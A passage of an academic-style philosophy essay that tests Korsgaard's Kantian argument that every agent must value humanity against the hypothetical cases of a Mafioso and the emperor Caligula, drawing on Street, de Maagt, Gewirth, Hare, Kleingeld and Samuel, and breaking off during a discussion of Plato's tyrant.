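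Korsgaard's concession allows that the code could really obligate the Mafioso without obligating him on balance, because a real obligation can be outweighed. If you have promised to meet someone for lunch and you come across a road accident, you should stop and help, even though the promise still obligates you. Korsgaard also says that when someone reflects on his impulse to break a burdensome promise and rejects it, the rejection gives him a motive to keep the promise. The Mafioso could presumably reject his impulse to kill in the same way, even when he is about to act on it, and so gain a motive not to kill.

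On the other hand, Korsgaard says reflection would lead the Mafioso to give up his role, which is closer to Velleman's reading. Her remarks on him don't settle which reading is right. The orthodox reading makes the stronger claim, and it awkwardly implies that someone who has thought hard about his code for forty years, and still holds it, must have reflected inadequately.

### Is "reflect further" a neutral demand?

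Suppose the Mafioso agrees to reflect on why he should kill his friend. He says that the friend talked to the police, and that this matters because a man of honour doesn't forgive treachery. Asked why he should be a man of honour, he says that any other life would be contemptible, and gives no further reason.

Korsgaard would tell the Mafioso to keep reflecting. As O'Shea reports, she thinks reflection should end only where asking "why?" again would be impossible, unnecessary or incoherent, and we can clearly still ask the Mafioso why. So far, the demand applies equally to a nurse, whose reasons for nursing would run out in the same way.

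The demand for further reflection stops being neutral if only one answer can satisfy it. If we say that the Mafioso has reflected enough only when he arrives at the value of humanity, it is true by definition that adequate reflection leads there, and he has no reason to be impressed. A fair test would fix the standard in advance. We might require him to know the facts, be calm and listen to his victims' families, and let him take as long as he likes. But meeting that standard doesn't guarantee that he will give up his code.

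A Kantian can reply that the result comes from an argument, not a definition. If someone accepts some axioms but hasn't noticed what they entail, it isn't biased to tell him that he has more thinking to do. That seems right, but the criticism that the Mafioso stopped reflecting too early depends on Korsgaard's argument that having any practical identity commits him to valuing humanity. If that argument is unsound, calling his reflection inadequate only expresses disagreement with her. Mitchell-Yellin's diagnosis therefore can't give the orthodox position much independent support.

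O'Shea points out that showing a person must have some practical identity doesn't show which one he should have. He considers a reply on Korsgaard's behalf, that the moral law requires some identities, forbids others and leaves the rest optional. O'Shea objects that this gives too little guidance about the optional ones. The Mafioso can object to an earlier step, since he is asking why he should accept the moral law.

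Carla Bagnoli (2009), in *The Mafioso Case*, openly builds a moral requirement into reflection. She argues that proper practical reflection involves relating to others as having equal standing, and that immoralists aren't fully autonomous because they can't do this. She claims only that it would make sense for them to change, not that they are rationally required to be moral on pain of incoherence. This is easier to believe than Korsgaard's claim, partly because it is weaker. A critic could agree that leaving the mob would make sense to the Mafioso, but add that staying would too.

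### What the Mafioso would have to accept

For Korsgaard's reply to succeed, the Mafioso would have to accept that his honour has value only because his humanity does. He could say instead that his humanity has value only because of his honour, and that a human life without honour is worth nothing. He would also have to accept that valuing humanity in himself commits him to valuing it in the people he kills. Korsgaard argues for each step separately.

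Even then, he would have to put his humanity before his role when the two conflict. Cohen denies that commitments to general principles always take priority over loyalties to particular people and groups. Cohen's own identity includes being Jewish and a Fellow of All Souls College, Oxford. Downing answers that a person can give up any of his particular identities but not his identity as a free agent, which must therefore always come first.

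Even if the Mafioso can't give up his humanity, it doesn't quite follow that his humanity should settle what he does. He can't stop being his father's son either, and it isn't obvious that this should settle the matter. If he can't give up his humanity, he can resolve its conflict with his life in the mob only by leaving the mob. But he could leave the conflict unresolved and go on killing people, knowing that he is at odds with himself. To rule this out, Korsgaard has to convince him that he fails as an agent by being divided in this way, and that this failure is worse than betraying the family.

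## Must Caligula value his own humanity?

Korsgaard's case against the Mafioso depends on the claim that anyone who acts has already valued his own humanity by treating something as a reason. Caligula is a clearer test of this claim than the Mafioso because he has no code of honour to defend and no old friend he would rather spare.

Korsgaard's argument requires Caligula to value his capacity to set ends and act on reasons for its own sake, as the source of all his reasons. Vanity doesn't meet this requirement. An emperor who builds temples to himself may prize his looks and ancestry without ever thinking about this capacity, which ordinary people have too. This step of the argument doesn't yet require him to value the humanity of his prisoners.

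### What he can easily grant

Caligula can grant that he has to act. He could stay in bed all day, but he would have decided to. (David Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent, which is an objection to the whole strategy and not to this step.)

Caligula can also grant that in acting he treats something as a reason. Korsgaard holds that even a man who decides to follow every desire as it comes is acting on a principle. Caligula can accept this, since he has a principle and sticks to it.

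It is less clear that Caligula must have a practical identity, a description under which he values himself. A man who tortures for fun might be proud of being a torturer, but Gibbard's Caligula, whose policy is to maximise other people's suffering, could follow it without thinking of himself at all. As he sees it, the reason to heat the irons is that they will hurt. Many ordinary reasons are like this. Someone who pulls a child out of a pond does it because the child is drowning, and would be puzzled if asked under what description he valued himself at the time.

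Korsgaard can reply that Caligula has an identity whether or not he thinks about it, because anyone who acts on a principle identifies with it. That is probably true in a thin sense. But in that sense an identity is little more than a principle someone acts on, and acting on a principle isn't the same as valuing yourself.

### From identity to humanity

Suppose Caligula lets this pass and agrees that he values himself as a torturer. Brown, in *Kantian Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Identities*, reconstructs the argument that is supposed to take him from there to his humanity:

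1. To value anything rationally, I must have reasons to value it.
2. To have such reasons, I must value a particular practical identity from which they spring.
3. To value that identity rationally, I must have reasons to value it.
4. To have those reasons, I must value my identity as a rational human agent.

So to value anything rationally, I must value my identity as a rational human agent. Brown mainly attacks the fourth premise, with the example of Miguel, a Catholic, a patriot and a physician who sometimes withdraws painful life-sustaining treatment. A new priest preaches against euthanasia and nationalism, and six months later Miguel has lost his faith. He has judged his Catholicism as a patriot and a physician, without asking what he thinks simply as a rational agent. Perhaps he ought to have asked, but a transcendental argument is about what is possible, so Korsgaard would have to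 show that he couldn't have judged his faith without asking, and he apparently could.

Gibbard's Caligula can't copy Miguel, because he has only one policy and nothing to check it against. If he keeps asking why, he must either stop at the suffering or go on to something deeper. Korsgaard thinks there is something deeper, and her example is a communitarian, who urges that people need particular ties to a family or a tradition. Once the communitarian sees that human beings in general need such ties, he has a new and universal conception of himself as an animal that needs to live in a community. His own ties will keep giving him reasons only if he endorses being that sort of animal. In the same way, Caligula might read Korsgaard and learn that he is an animal that needs some practical identity. She would then ask him whether it really matters what such animals do, and she thinks he must say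 yes.

Caligula could say that he values his own humanity and mean only that he cares a great deal about what human beings do, because much of it causes suffering. He would not be agreeing that human beings matter, or that he does.

Korsgaard borrows the missing step from Kant. On this view, things are important because they are important to us, so we must take ourselves to be important. Caligula can resist this argument in two ways.

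Caligula could deny that his valuing torture makes it worthwhile. An astronomer who admires Saturn's rings doesn't think that his looking put them there, and Caligula might think the same about the worth of suffering. This is a natural reply, but the critics describe him as fully informed. If Korsgaard is right that nothing has value until someone values it, he knows this, and he can't go on believing that torture was worthwhile before anyone cared about it. Street can't offer him this reply, because she too rejects realism. A realist can, while adding that Caligula values the wrong thing.

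Even if Caligula accepts that torture is worth pursuing only because he values it, it doesn't follow that he must value his own capacity to value things. Medicine is worth having only because people fall ill, but that doesn't make illness valuable. Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy’s Objective Value*, reports Andrea Sangiovanni's related objection that our reasons for affirming that something is good are distinct from our views about what valuing consists in. Caligula could accept, as a theory, Korsgaard's whole account of where value comes from and still torture people for the sake of their suffering.

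### Agency as a tool

Unlike an illness, Caligula's capacity to choose is useful to him, so he values it as a means, but not for its own sake.

Suppose Gibbard's Caligula expects to torture 1,000 people in the rest of his life. A physician offers him a drug that will permanently destroy his ability to reason, and his uncle Claudius promises to torture 2,000 people if he takes it. Caligula takes the drug. He values his capacity to set ends only as a means, so he will give it up for a more effective one.

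Korsgaard says in the lectures that a person must "endorse" his own humanity if he is to act at all, and in the later book that he must "value" it. Caligula could accept the first claim. He relies on his capacity to choose and, as things stand, doesn't want to lose it, which is a sort of endorsement. But this doesn't amount to treating his humanity as an end in itself.

Even if Caligula had to value his own humanity for its own sake, he might not have to value it very much. Brown describes a paramedic, Teresa, who tells injured people that their wounds aren't serious because it keeps them calm. If Kant was right about lying, she doesn't fully respect their humanity. Brown allows that she may be making a moral mistake, but points out that Korsgaard's argument doesn't show this, because proving that Teresa must value humanity doesn't prove that she must value it more than her patients' comfort.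 Caligula could likewise value his own reason at 5, on a scale where each victim counts as 1. He would then refuse the drug if it gave him four extra victims and take it if it gave him six.

Korsgaard partly accepts this. In a note to the lectures, she says that the laws of our deeper identity do not always have to override the others, and that she has no account of how to settle such conflicts. Stern and Watts (2019), in *Valuing humanity*, draw on Kierkegaard to argue that she can't leave this open. They think her argument works only if humanity has absolute value, and that this is more value than anyone should place on it. If they are right, a Caligula who sets the value of his humanity at 5 has not accepted her conclusion, but it is hard to find a step in her argument that would make him set it higher.

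### Korsgaard's revised argument

In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) changes the weakest part of the argument, the general thesis that the condition of all value must itself be valuable. Readers had objected to this thesis for years, and she now thinks she can do without it.

Korsgaard's new argument starts from what it is to value a person. If your friend loves model trains, you might spend a Saturday with her at an exhibition even though you find trains dull. You treat the exhibition as worth visiting because she cares about it, and doing so is part of valuing her. Korsgaard thinks you do the same for yourself all the time. You treat the things you care about as worth pursuing "for no further reason than that they are your interests", and in doing so you value yourself. The example of medicine and illness doesn't count against this argument, because Korsgaard no longer infers the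 value of a source from the value of what it produces.

Korsgaard also separates two things that valuing your humanity might mean. You might regard it as a valuable property, the way someone who avoids drugs that would damage his brain regards his intelligence. Or you might regard it as giving you a certain standing, as citizenship gives you the right to vote. She thinks Kant's argument is mainly about standing. If you decide to write a book, you make a law for your later self and claim the authority to make it. The decision commits her to working on the book even on days when she would rather do something else. She can drop it if she changes her mind about whether it is worth writing, but not just because she doesn't feel like working on it.

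This is a better argument, and it makes the comparison with a chisel look too simple. If Caligula plans a year of torture and makes himself keep to the plan when he gets bored, he is treating his earlier decision as having authority over him, which is not how a carpenter treats a chisel.

Still, Caligula can use this authority without valuing it for its own sake, just as a man might vote at every election but care about his vote only because it helps his party win. Korsgaard suggests that we should value our standing itself, and that avoiding too much drink is then like staying sober to vote. Caligula also stays sober, but only because he would make mistakes as emperor if he were drunk.

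The argument about interests is harder to answer, and its force depends on which Caligula we have in mind. The one who tortures for fun treats his own amusement as worth having, and there seems to be little he could say in its favour except that it is his. He does value himself in the way Korsgaard describes, and would probably accept that he does. But it isn't clear that he values his humanity, meaning his capacity to set ends by reason. Korsgaard herself says that when we treat what is good for us as mattering, we claim a status as beings who have a good, and that other animals have this status too. A dog, for example, can enjoy itself without setting ends by reason.

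Gibbard's Caligula seems to escape this argument altogether. He favours torture because people will suffer, not because he happens to be interested in their suffering. Suppose someone offers him a pill that will leave him caring only about roses. He would have a garden and be perfectly satisfied with it. If suffering mattered to him only because he was interested in it, he would lose nothing by taking the pill, since his new interests would count just as the old ones had. But he refuses it, because fewer people would suffer if he took it. For the same kind of reason, a mother would refuse a pill that stopped her caring about her daughter, and her refusal would show that she valued her daughter, not that she valued herself.

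Korsgaard could reply that, without realism, the suffering can get its value only from Caligula's interest in it. But Sangiovanni's distinction applies here too. Caligula's interest may explain how suffering came to count in favour of anything for him, but it isn't the consideration he acts on, which is what the new argument was supposed to rest on. So the argument seems to work against a Caligula who wants fun but not against one who wants suffering, and the Kantian needs a conclusion that holds for both.

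### Street's dilemma

Street (2012), in *Coming to Terms with Contingency*, raises a problem that would affect any version of the argument. The argument's conclusion has the form "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity", and she thinks the "must" is ambiguous.

We could take the sentence as a normative claim that every agent has a reason to value his humanity. That reason can't come from Caligula's contingent values, because the Kantian wants it to hold whatever those values are. Street concludes that it would have to hold independently of what anyone values, which is the robust realism that constructivists are trying to avoid. Erkan reports a similar complaint by the Kant scholar Paul Guyer, who thinks that Korsgaard must eventually appeal to the objective value of being rational or of being an agent.

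We could instead take it as a conceptual claim, like "to be a parent, one needs to have children". That is true, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to have children. Similarly, Street says that someone who takes nothing to be a reason isn't an agent, but that this doesn't give him a reason to start taking things to be reasons.

The two readings have different logical forms. Let A(x) mean that x is an agent, V(x) that x values his humanity, and R(x) that x has a reason to value it:

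- Normative: ∀x (A(x) → R(x))
- Conceptual: necessarily, ∀x (A(x) → V(x))

Street is right that the conceptual claim doesn't entail the normative one, but she makes the conceptual claim sound more harmless than it is. If it were true, Caligula would already value his humanity simply because he is an agent. On Street's own theory, an agent's reasons follow from what he values. So although Caligula would have no reason to value his humanity, he would have reasons to do whatever valuing it requires, and so would everyone else, a result that could satisfy a Kantian.

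The conceptual claim that nobody can be an agent without valuing his own humanity would, if true, also rule out some versions of the counterexample. A Caligula who treats his reason as a mere tool would be impossible, like a childless parent. The dilemma doesn't help us decide whether the claim is true, but the drug and the pill give us some grounds for thinking it false.

### Reasons that come with any end

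Sem de Maagt replied to Street in 2019 by appealing to a principle she already accepts. Street thinks that taking the means to your ends is part of what it is to value something, and that people have reasons to take those means. So she can't object in general to deriving reasons from a conceptual truth.

De Maagt then applies the principle to ends in general. If you want a drink and there is only water, you have a reason to drink the water, unless you would rather give up on having a drink. This reason depends on your particular end. But some means are necessary for any end. You have to be alive to play chess, study philosophy or start a family, and even someone who commits suicide has to be alive to do it. So every agent has a reason to want to be alive, whatever else he wants. De Maagt calls these categorical instrumental reasons, and takes the approach from the philosopher Alan Gewirth.

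He thinks this leaves Street with a dilemma. If she gives up the principle about means and ends, she must also give up her own theory of reasons. If she keeps it, she has to admit that Kantian constructivism is a coherent project. He adds that this admission would undermine her position, because her main argument for Humean constructivism is that the Kantian alternative fails.

The reply is effective against the claim that Kantians must choose between realism and empty definitions, but less effective against Humean constructivism. Humeans can accept that every agent has some reason to stay alive, since they mainly deny that every agent has moral reasons.

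De Maagt's reasons count as categorical on the usual definition, because Caligula has them whatever he wants, but they still depend on his wanting something. De Maagt shows at most that, for every end e, if Caligula has e as an end, then he has a reason to secure the means m. Since every agent has some end, every agent has a reason to secure m. But on each occasion a particular end supplies that reason and determines how strong it is. Caligula's reason to stay alive, for example, comes from his desire to torture more people. Moral duties aren't supposed to depend on an agent's ends in this way.

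His other ends can therefore outweigh it. If Caligula would torture only 1,000 people, but Claudius will torture 2,000 as soon as he inherits the throne, then Caligula has a reason to go on living so that he can torture the 1,000, but a stronger reason to drink poison so that Claudius will torture the 2,000. De Maagt concedes that someone set on suicide has a reason to stay alive only for long enough to carry it out, and that this makes the result look trivial. The problem extends beyond suicide because, although you need to be alive to act, some of your ends can come about after you die, as when your will is carried out.

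To get beyond this, de Maagt suggests looking for further means that every agent needs, such as freedom. On a republican view, you are free only if you are not subject to another person's will. He thinks one might argue that this freedom requires a civic condition, a shared order that protects everyone from such subjection. That would be a much more interesting result, because it would give Caligula a reason to want institutions that he is destroying.

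It is doubtful that Caligula needs other people to respect his freedom in order to pursue his ends. Even a prisoner in a cell can pursue some ends, such as counting the bricks, so the freedom that every possible end requires must be small. The emperor is also less subject to another person's will than anyone else in Rome, largely because he denies freedom to others. A Kantian might warn that his guards could turn on him, but the ideally coherent Caligula already pays them well to keep them loyal.

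De Maagt's approach also doesn't show that Caligula must value his humanity as an end in itself, which is what Korsgaard most wanted to prove. If Caligula needs life, a clear head and some freedom for every end he could have, he has reason to value them as tools, which he already does. De Maagt doubts that Korsgaard could accept his version, since she has argued that the principle of taking the means to our ends cannot stand alone and gives us reasons only if there are already good ends.

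He acknowledges that this is still far from morality. Caligula's reason to protect his own life would become important if it committed him to protecting everyone else's, but showing that takes a further argument. Korsgaard offers more than one. In *Korsgaard's Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, de Maagt (2018) argues that her attempt to derive duties to others from the mere fact of being an agent fails, though he leaves open that another Kantian version might succeed.

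## Must Caligula value his victims?

Even if Caligula concedes that his own humanity is valuable in itself, he may still think that his victims' humanity is worthless. Kantians have several arguments that he must value it too, and the oldest starts from Kant's own test for principles of action.

### A world of torturers

Kant tells us to act only on a maxim, or principle of action, that we can at the same time will to become a universal law. Caligula's maxim is "I will torture others when it pleases me." To test it, he has to imagine a world in which everyone acts on it. The maxim fails if he can't conceive of such a world, or if he can conceive of it but can't will it.

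In Kant's clearest example of an inconceivable world, a man borrows money on a promise to repay that he doesn't mean to keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the practice of promising would soon disappear. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, explains why violence is different. Promising is a convention that dies out if everyone breaks its rules, but killing depends only on the laws of nature. She imagines mothers who kill babies that cry more than average at night, to get some sleep, and sees no logical contradiction in every mother doing so. Torture is like killing in this respect, because hot iron burns however many people use it. Barbara Herman likewise thought a world in which people kill whenever it is convenient was conceivable, remarking that "Hobbes described it in some detail" (quoted in Kleingeld 2018, *A Contradiction of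 the Right Kind*).

Korsgaard therefore looks for a practical contradiction instead of a logical one. On her reading, a maxim fails if its universal adoption would defeat the agent's own purpose. For example, if everyone made false promises to get loans, the promises would bring in no money because nobody would lend. This test raises some difficulty for the Caligula who tortures for fun. He can torture people at leisure only because his guards obey him, and if everyone adopted his maxim, the guards would do as they pleased and might torture him. But he could still hurt some people without an emperor's power, so his purpose would not be entirely defeated.

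Gibbard's Caligula, who wants as much suffering as possible, would welcome a world of torturers. Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, notices a similar problem with the maxim of killing a few people to save many. If everyone adopted this maxim, more people would survive, so its universal adoption would serve the agent's purpose.

A world of torturers is conceivable, so the question is whether Caligula can will it, knowing that he could be a victim in it. Kleingeld thinks nobody can will a universal law of violence. A rational being wills the means to his ends, and because he can't foresee all the ends he will have, he wills to keep his general ability to pursue them. If he also wills that others may destroy that ability whenever they like, he contradicts himself. Her examples are about killing, but the argument seems to cover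 torture too, since torture leaves its victim largely unable to pursue his ends.

Some Kantians worry that this result would be too weak even if it held. Kant associates maxims that we can conceive but not will as universal laws with duties that leave us some latitude. The duty to help others, for example, lets us choose whom to help and when. Herman asked whether we may then sometimes kill, just as we may sometimes not help. Kleingeld replies that someone with a policy of helping people may pass up a particular chance to help, but nobody may act on a policy of never helping. By the same reasoning, Caligula may not act on his policy of torture even once.

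This would settle the matter if Caligula willed that everyone should act as he does, but he wills that he should torture people and that nobody should torture him. Kleingeld accepts that an immoral agent's attitudes are compatible in this way. The agent meets a contradiction only if he asks whether he could will a single principle for himself and everyone else. Korsgaard likewise says that Kant doesn't claim that immoral conduct is itself contradictory.

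So the universal law test needs a further premise, that a person should act only on principles he could will for everyone. Kant defends that premise separately, by appeal to autonomy. Caligula can reject it and still act on a principle, though the principle will make an exception for him.

### The fanatic who makes no exception

R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, thought that the meaning of moral words rules out such exceptions, because he took moral judgements to be universal prescriptions. *Richard Hare*, an online introduction to his work, gives the example of a promise. If you think it would be wrong for me to break a promise to you, but not wrong for you to break the same promise to me if our roles were reversed, you have made a mistake in your reasoning. So if Caligula says that he ought to torture a prisoner, he must also prescribe that someone torture him if he is ever in the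 prisoner's place.

Most people would back down at this point, but a fanatic might not. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008), a blog post on Hare's theory, describes a Nazi so committed to the cause that he would prescribe his own extermination if he turned out to be Jewish.

Gibbard's Caligula is a fanatic of this kind. He wants more suffering and doesn't care whose it is, so he can sincerely say that if he were in the prisoner's place, someone should torture him. The Caligula who tortures for fun wouldn't enjoy being tortured himself. But he can escape Hare's argument by not making moral judgements, since he can torture the prisoner without claiming that he or anyone else ought to.

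A Kantian might say that the fanatic has confused Kant's test with the Golden Rule, which tells us not to do to others what we don't want them to do to us. Kleingeld points out that the Golden Rule may give a masochist a different result than it gives other people, because the result depends on what a person happens to want. Kant's test is supposed to give everyone the same result, since every rational being wills the means to his present and future ends.

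Gibbard's Caligula does will the means to his end, but he values his own abilities only for the suffering they produce. He refused a pill that would have left him caring only about roses, and he has no wish to protect his ability to pursue whatever he might someday want. He can wholeheartedly will universal torture if it would cost him that ability but produce a thousand times as much suffering.

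A Kantian could show that Caligula is inconsistent only by adding the premise that a rational being puts his own future agency ahead of any particular end. Korsgaard warns against building moral content into the idea of rational willing, because that would make the argument circular. The added premise isn't obviously moral, but nothing in Caligula's standpoint commits him to it.

Hare later tried to strengthen his argument against the fanatic. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that if you fully grasp what it is like to be the victim, you will want what the victim wants, just as strongly, for the hypothetical case in which you are the victim. Caligula would then have to weigh his aims against a preference of his own as strong as the prisoner's.

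It isn't clear that he would have such a preference. What you want now for some future situation can differ from what you would want if you were in it. A drinker who tells his friends to ignore him if he begs for whisky may know exactly how much he will want it. Caligula could likewise tell others to ignore him if he begs for mercy, knowing how much he would want it.

### From what I need to what others owe me

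The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to reach the victims without asking Caligula to imagine being one. His book *Reason and Morality* (1978) starts from what anyone needs in order to act. Beyleveld, in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, restates the argument in a form that Gewirth endorsed. People need some things whatever they are trying to do, including life, health, food, shelter, freedom of action and accurate information. Gewirth groups these under freedom and well-being. Slightly simplified, and in Caligula's voice, the argument runs:

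1. I act for purposes that I have chosen.
2. So I value those purposes enough to pursue them.
3. If I need something to achieve a purpose, I ought to secure it or give up the purpose.
4. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose I might have.
5. So I ought to defend my freedom and well-being, unless I am willing to lose them.
6. Other people could take them from me. So other people ought not to take them against my will, which means that I have a right to them.
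7. I have this right simply because I am an agent.
8. So every agent has the same right.

The argument's conclusion would forbid nearly everything Caligula enjoys. Its first five steps, which don't yet involve other people, resemble De Maagt's argument about reasons that come with having any end.

Caligula might resist the seventh step by saying that he has the right because he is emperor. Gewirth has a good answer. If Caligula's rank gave him the right, he would have to admit that he would lose it if someone deposed him. But the argument for claiming the right does not depend on his rank. A deposed Caligula would still have purposes and need freedom, so he would still have to claim it. And if being an agent is enough to give Caligula the right, his prisoners have it too. Even Bernard Williams, who thinks that arguments of this kind fail, accepts that inference.

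Williams objects to the sixth step, where Caligula moves from "I need this" to "others ought not to interfere". Suppose one of his officers is planning to kill him. Caligula needs to stay alive, so he has a reason to arrest the officer. It doesn't follow that the officer, who may badly need a new emperor, has any reason to hold back. Caligula can understand this and still arrest him.

The gap is easier to see in symbols. Let O(x, a) mean that x ought to do a, and let c be Caligula:

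- Fifth step: O(c, defend c's freedom)
- Sixth step: for every other agent y, O(y, leave c's freedom alone)

The person who ought to do something has changed, and nothing in the first five steps justifies the change.

Beyleveld reports two further points from Williams. First, if needing freedom for my purposes gave me a right to it, I would also have a right to achieve those purposes, because I need the freedom only because I want to achieve them. Caligula could then claim a right to a steady supply of prisoners. Second, although Caligula won't grant other people a right to attack him, he needn't claim a right not to be attacked. He might refuse to talk about rights at all.

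Consistency requires Caligula to apply the fifth step to other people. If he ought to defend his freedom because he is an agent, his prisoners ought to defend theirs for the same reason. He can accept that and still try to stop them from escaping.

Beyleveld thinks Williams has refuted an argument Gewirth never made. On Beyleveld's account, Caligula has to accept the fifth step because anyone who denied it would fail to understand what it is to be an agent, and not simply because Caligula wants things.

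Beyleveld also offers a derivation that does not use the claim to a right. Because Caligula is an agent, he must accept that his prisoner ought to defend herself. Beyleveld infers that Caligula must regard his own agency as the reason she ought to do so. Her authority over herself then rests on something whose authority he already recognises, so he must respect her authority too.

This seems to confuse why Caligula has to accept a claim with why the claim is true. Anyone who can count has to accept that seven is more than five, but the ability to count isn't what makes it true. Beyleveld recognizes the distinction, and argues that the two explanations coincide for commitments that no agent can deny. But Caligula's agency explains at most why he can't deny that the prisoner ought to resist. She ought to resist because she is an agent with purposes of her own, and this doesn't yet give Caligula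 a reason to let her succeed.

The argument depends on the premise that what every agent must accept about defending himself also binds other people in how they treat him. Caligula can reject this premise without giving up any belief about his own agency.

### Reasons that others can share

Korsgaard thinks that arguments like Gewirth's fail because they start from private reasons and rely on consistency to make them public, though Beyleveld denies that Gewirth starts there. In her view reasons were never private. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a language that was in principle impossible to communicate, because nothing would count as using its words wrongly. A person can also be wrong about his reasons, so she concludes that it must be possible to share them. But she grants that someone could have a personal language as long as he could teach it to others,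 and Caligula's reasons meet that standard, since he could explain them and even train an apprentice. If his policy is that each person should pursue his own ends, he can state it publicly, accept it for everyone and expect his enemies to follow it too without contradicting himself. In an essay on the reasons we can share, Korsgaard contrasts a reason for each person to promote her own happiness with a reason for anyone to promote anyone's. People can understand and discuss both, but only the second sort would make the prisoners' happiness Caligula's concern. Her argument therefore needs the premise that if others can share a reason, they already have it, and Caligula can deny that premise in language others understand.

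Korsgaard also makes a more direct appeal. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who says, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" She thinks you would realise that you would resent it as well as dislike it, and that in resenting it you would think your tormentor had an obligation to stop, simply because you are someone. But the stranger is someone too, and you acknowledged this when you heard the question as words and not as noise.

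Caligula would readily admit that the stranger is someone, since his enjoyment of the torture depends on it. Beyleveld points out that the remarks about language help to show only that the victim is an agent. The moral conclusion depends on the earlier claim that you place others under an obligation just by being human.

Caligula can avoid making that claim by not resenting anything. A boxer dislikes a punch on the nose without thinking that his opponent was obliged not to throw it. Caligula could take the same attitude to anyone who tortured him, even while screaming and struggling to get away.

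Few human beings could keep this up, and the real emperor presumably resented plots against him. A tyrant who resents such plots as injuries to a person, and not just as insults to an emperor, must either give up the resentment or accept that he has the same obligation to his victims that he thinks the plotters have to him. Coherence alone doesn't determine which he should do.

Perhaps Caligula commits himself to valuing others whenever he gives them an order. Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, sets out an argument along these lines by Stephen Darwall. If you make a demand and expect someone to treat it as a reason, you assume that he can see its authority for himself and freely act on it. So an officer who commands a soldier in this way also addresses him as an equal member of the moral community, and this limits what the officer can reasonably command. Korsgaard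 is tempted to say the same of any conversation in which we expect the other person to understand us.

Darwall distinguishes giving someone a reason by making a demand from frightening him into obedience. Caligula gives orders, but he can rely on fear and money to get them obeyed, without making demands in Darwall's sense. The real emperor liked to quote a line from a tragedy, "Let them hate, so long as they fear," according to the Roman biographer Suetonius.

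Darwall resists the idea that his view makes slavery a kind of contradiction. Korsgaard thinks he concedes too much, because it is especially perverse to issue commands to a person one treats as an object. That may be perverse, but a slave owner who relies on the whip doesn't need the slave to accept his authority.

### Recognising some people and recognising everyone

All these arguments begin with a complete agent and then try to connect him to other people. Samuel (2022), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, suspects this is the wrong place to begin. If someone promises himself that he will smile at strangers more often, and one morning he is too grumpy to do it, he breaks his promise but doesn't wrong the strangers. Samuel worries that Korsgaard's theory makes all our duties to others like this. If Caligula had to spare his prisoners only because he owed it to himself, then by torturing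 them he would let himself down but wouldn't wrong them.

Drawing on the German philosophers Fichte and Hegel, Samuel proposes instead that nobody can become an agent alone, because agency requires mutual recognition. By recognition he means more a practical attitude than a belief. Someone who recognises an object as holy, for example, handles it with care and gets anxious when others are rough with it, perhaps without ever thinking "this is holy".

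Recognising a person means treating her as someone who can recognise things herself, and so giving her judgements some authority. If you recognise a priest as a judge of what is holy and see him treat a saucer of mud as holy, you will at least wonder whether it is.

For Samuel, recognition must also be mutual in a demanding sense, something like watching a sunset together, where each person is aware of sharing the experience. It isn't enough for two friends to notice each other across a park if neither knows that the other has noticed.

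On Samuel's account of agency, we acquire the ability to step back from our inclinations through the resistance we meet from people who recognise us and whom we recognise. If so, Caligula could not have reflected on his cruelty and endorsed it unless he and somebody else had once recognised each other.

This would be a real constraint on him, but it concerns only some people. Let A(y) mean that y is an agent other than Caligula, and M(c, y) that Caligula and y recognise each other:

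- What agency requires: ∃y (A(y) ∧ M(c, y))
- What the Kantian needs: ∀y (A(y) → M(c, y))

The Kantian could close the gap with the premise that Caligula's prisoners also have whatever leads him to recognise his officers. But Caligula can say that he recognises his officers as officers and Claudius as his uncle.

Samuel's theory makes this reply easier to give, because he thinks we never recognise one another as bare agents, but always in some particular relation, such as friend, colleague or fellow citizen. In a courtroom, for example, someone is a witness only if the judge and jury recognise her as one. A passer-by who walks up to the stand uninvited and tells her story is not a witness, even if what she says is relevant. Similarly, Caligula needs his soldiers to recognise him as emperor, but he doesn't need this from the victims in his dungeon.

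Samuel doesn't claim that recognising some people logically commits anyone to recognising everyone. He has some sympathy with Darwall's attempt to derive the equal dignity of persons from relations of this kind, but isn't persuaded by it. He thinks universal personhood was hard won over the course of history, as smaller communities joined together, and is still incomplete. He can at least conceive of a society organised entirely around roles such as parent and child or subject and sovereign, as in the Confucian *Analects*, with no general status of being a person. Someone in that society who lost all his roles would in an important sense be nobody.

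Caligula might not even have to keep up the relations that made him an agent. Samuel allows that a person who has learned to reflect can go on doing so without constantly taking part in mutual recognition, though he notes that extreme isolation may damage the ability. Caligula might become a poor example of an agent, which would matter for Michael Smith's attempt to base morality on what an ideal agent would want, but he would not have to contradict himself.

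Even recognising everyone might not stop Caligula. If he recognised a prisoner in Samuel's sense, he would have to give some weight to her judgement that her pain is a reason for him to stop. But Samuel makes the authority of such judgements defeasible, so Caligula could take hers into account, find that other considerations outweigh it, and carry on.

Samuel can still criticise some Caligulas. He thinks people acquire duties along with the forms of social life that make them the agents they are. So if Caligula grew up among people who treat one another as persons, and still understands himself as one of them, he has duties to his victims that he can't dismiss as somebody else's morality. He would not have acquired those duties in this way if his society had recognised only kin and comrades, but the Kantian claim is supposed to cover that case too.

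## Is a tyrant a defective agent?

Some philosophers think Caligula can be consistent and still be a bad agent, much as a house with a leaking roof is a bad house. To defend this view, they need to show that he falls short as an agent and that he could avoid this only by being moral.

Korsgaard draws a comparison with houses in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (2008), an essay that first appeared in 1999, and develops it in her book *Self-Constitution* (2009). A house that lets in the rain fails by an internal standard, one that follows from what a house is. A builder can hardly ask why his roof should keep the rain out, because someone who doesn't care about that isn't trying to build a house. A mansion that blocks a whole neighbourhood's view of a lake is bad for the neighbours, but it may still be an excellent house. Everyone agrees that Caligula harms other people,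 but Korsgaard has to show that he also fails by the internal standards of agency.

### Plato's tyrant

Her account of how a person can fail in this way comes from Plato's *Republic*, which compares the soul to a city. Plato describes five ways of governing a soul. In the best, reason rules for the good of the whole. The other four get steadily worse:

- The timocratic person lives by honour. He may be unable to surrender even when surrender would be best for the city he is fighting for.
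- The oligarchic person lives by prudence and cares about money. He holds down his expensive desires by force, and a strong enough temptation can make him lose control.
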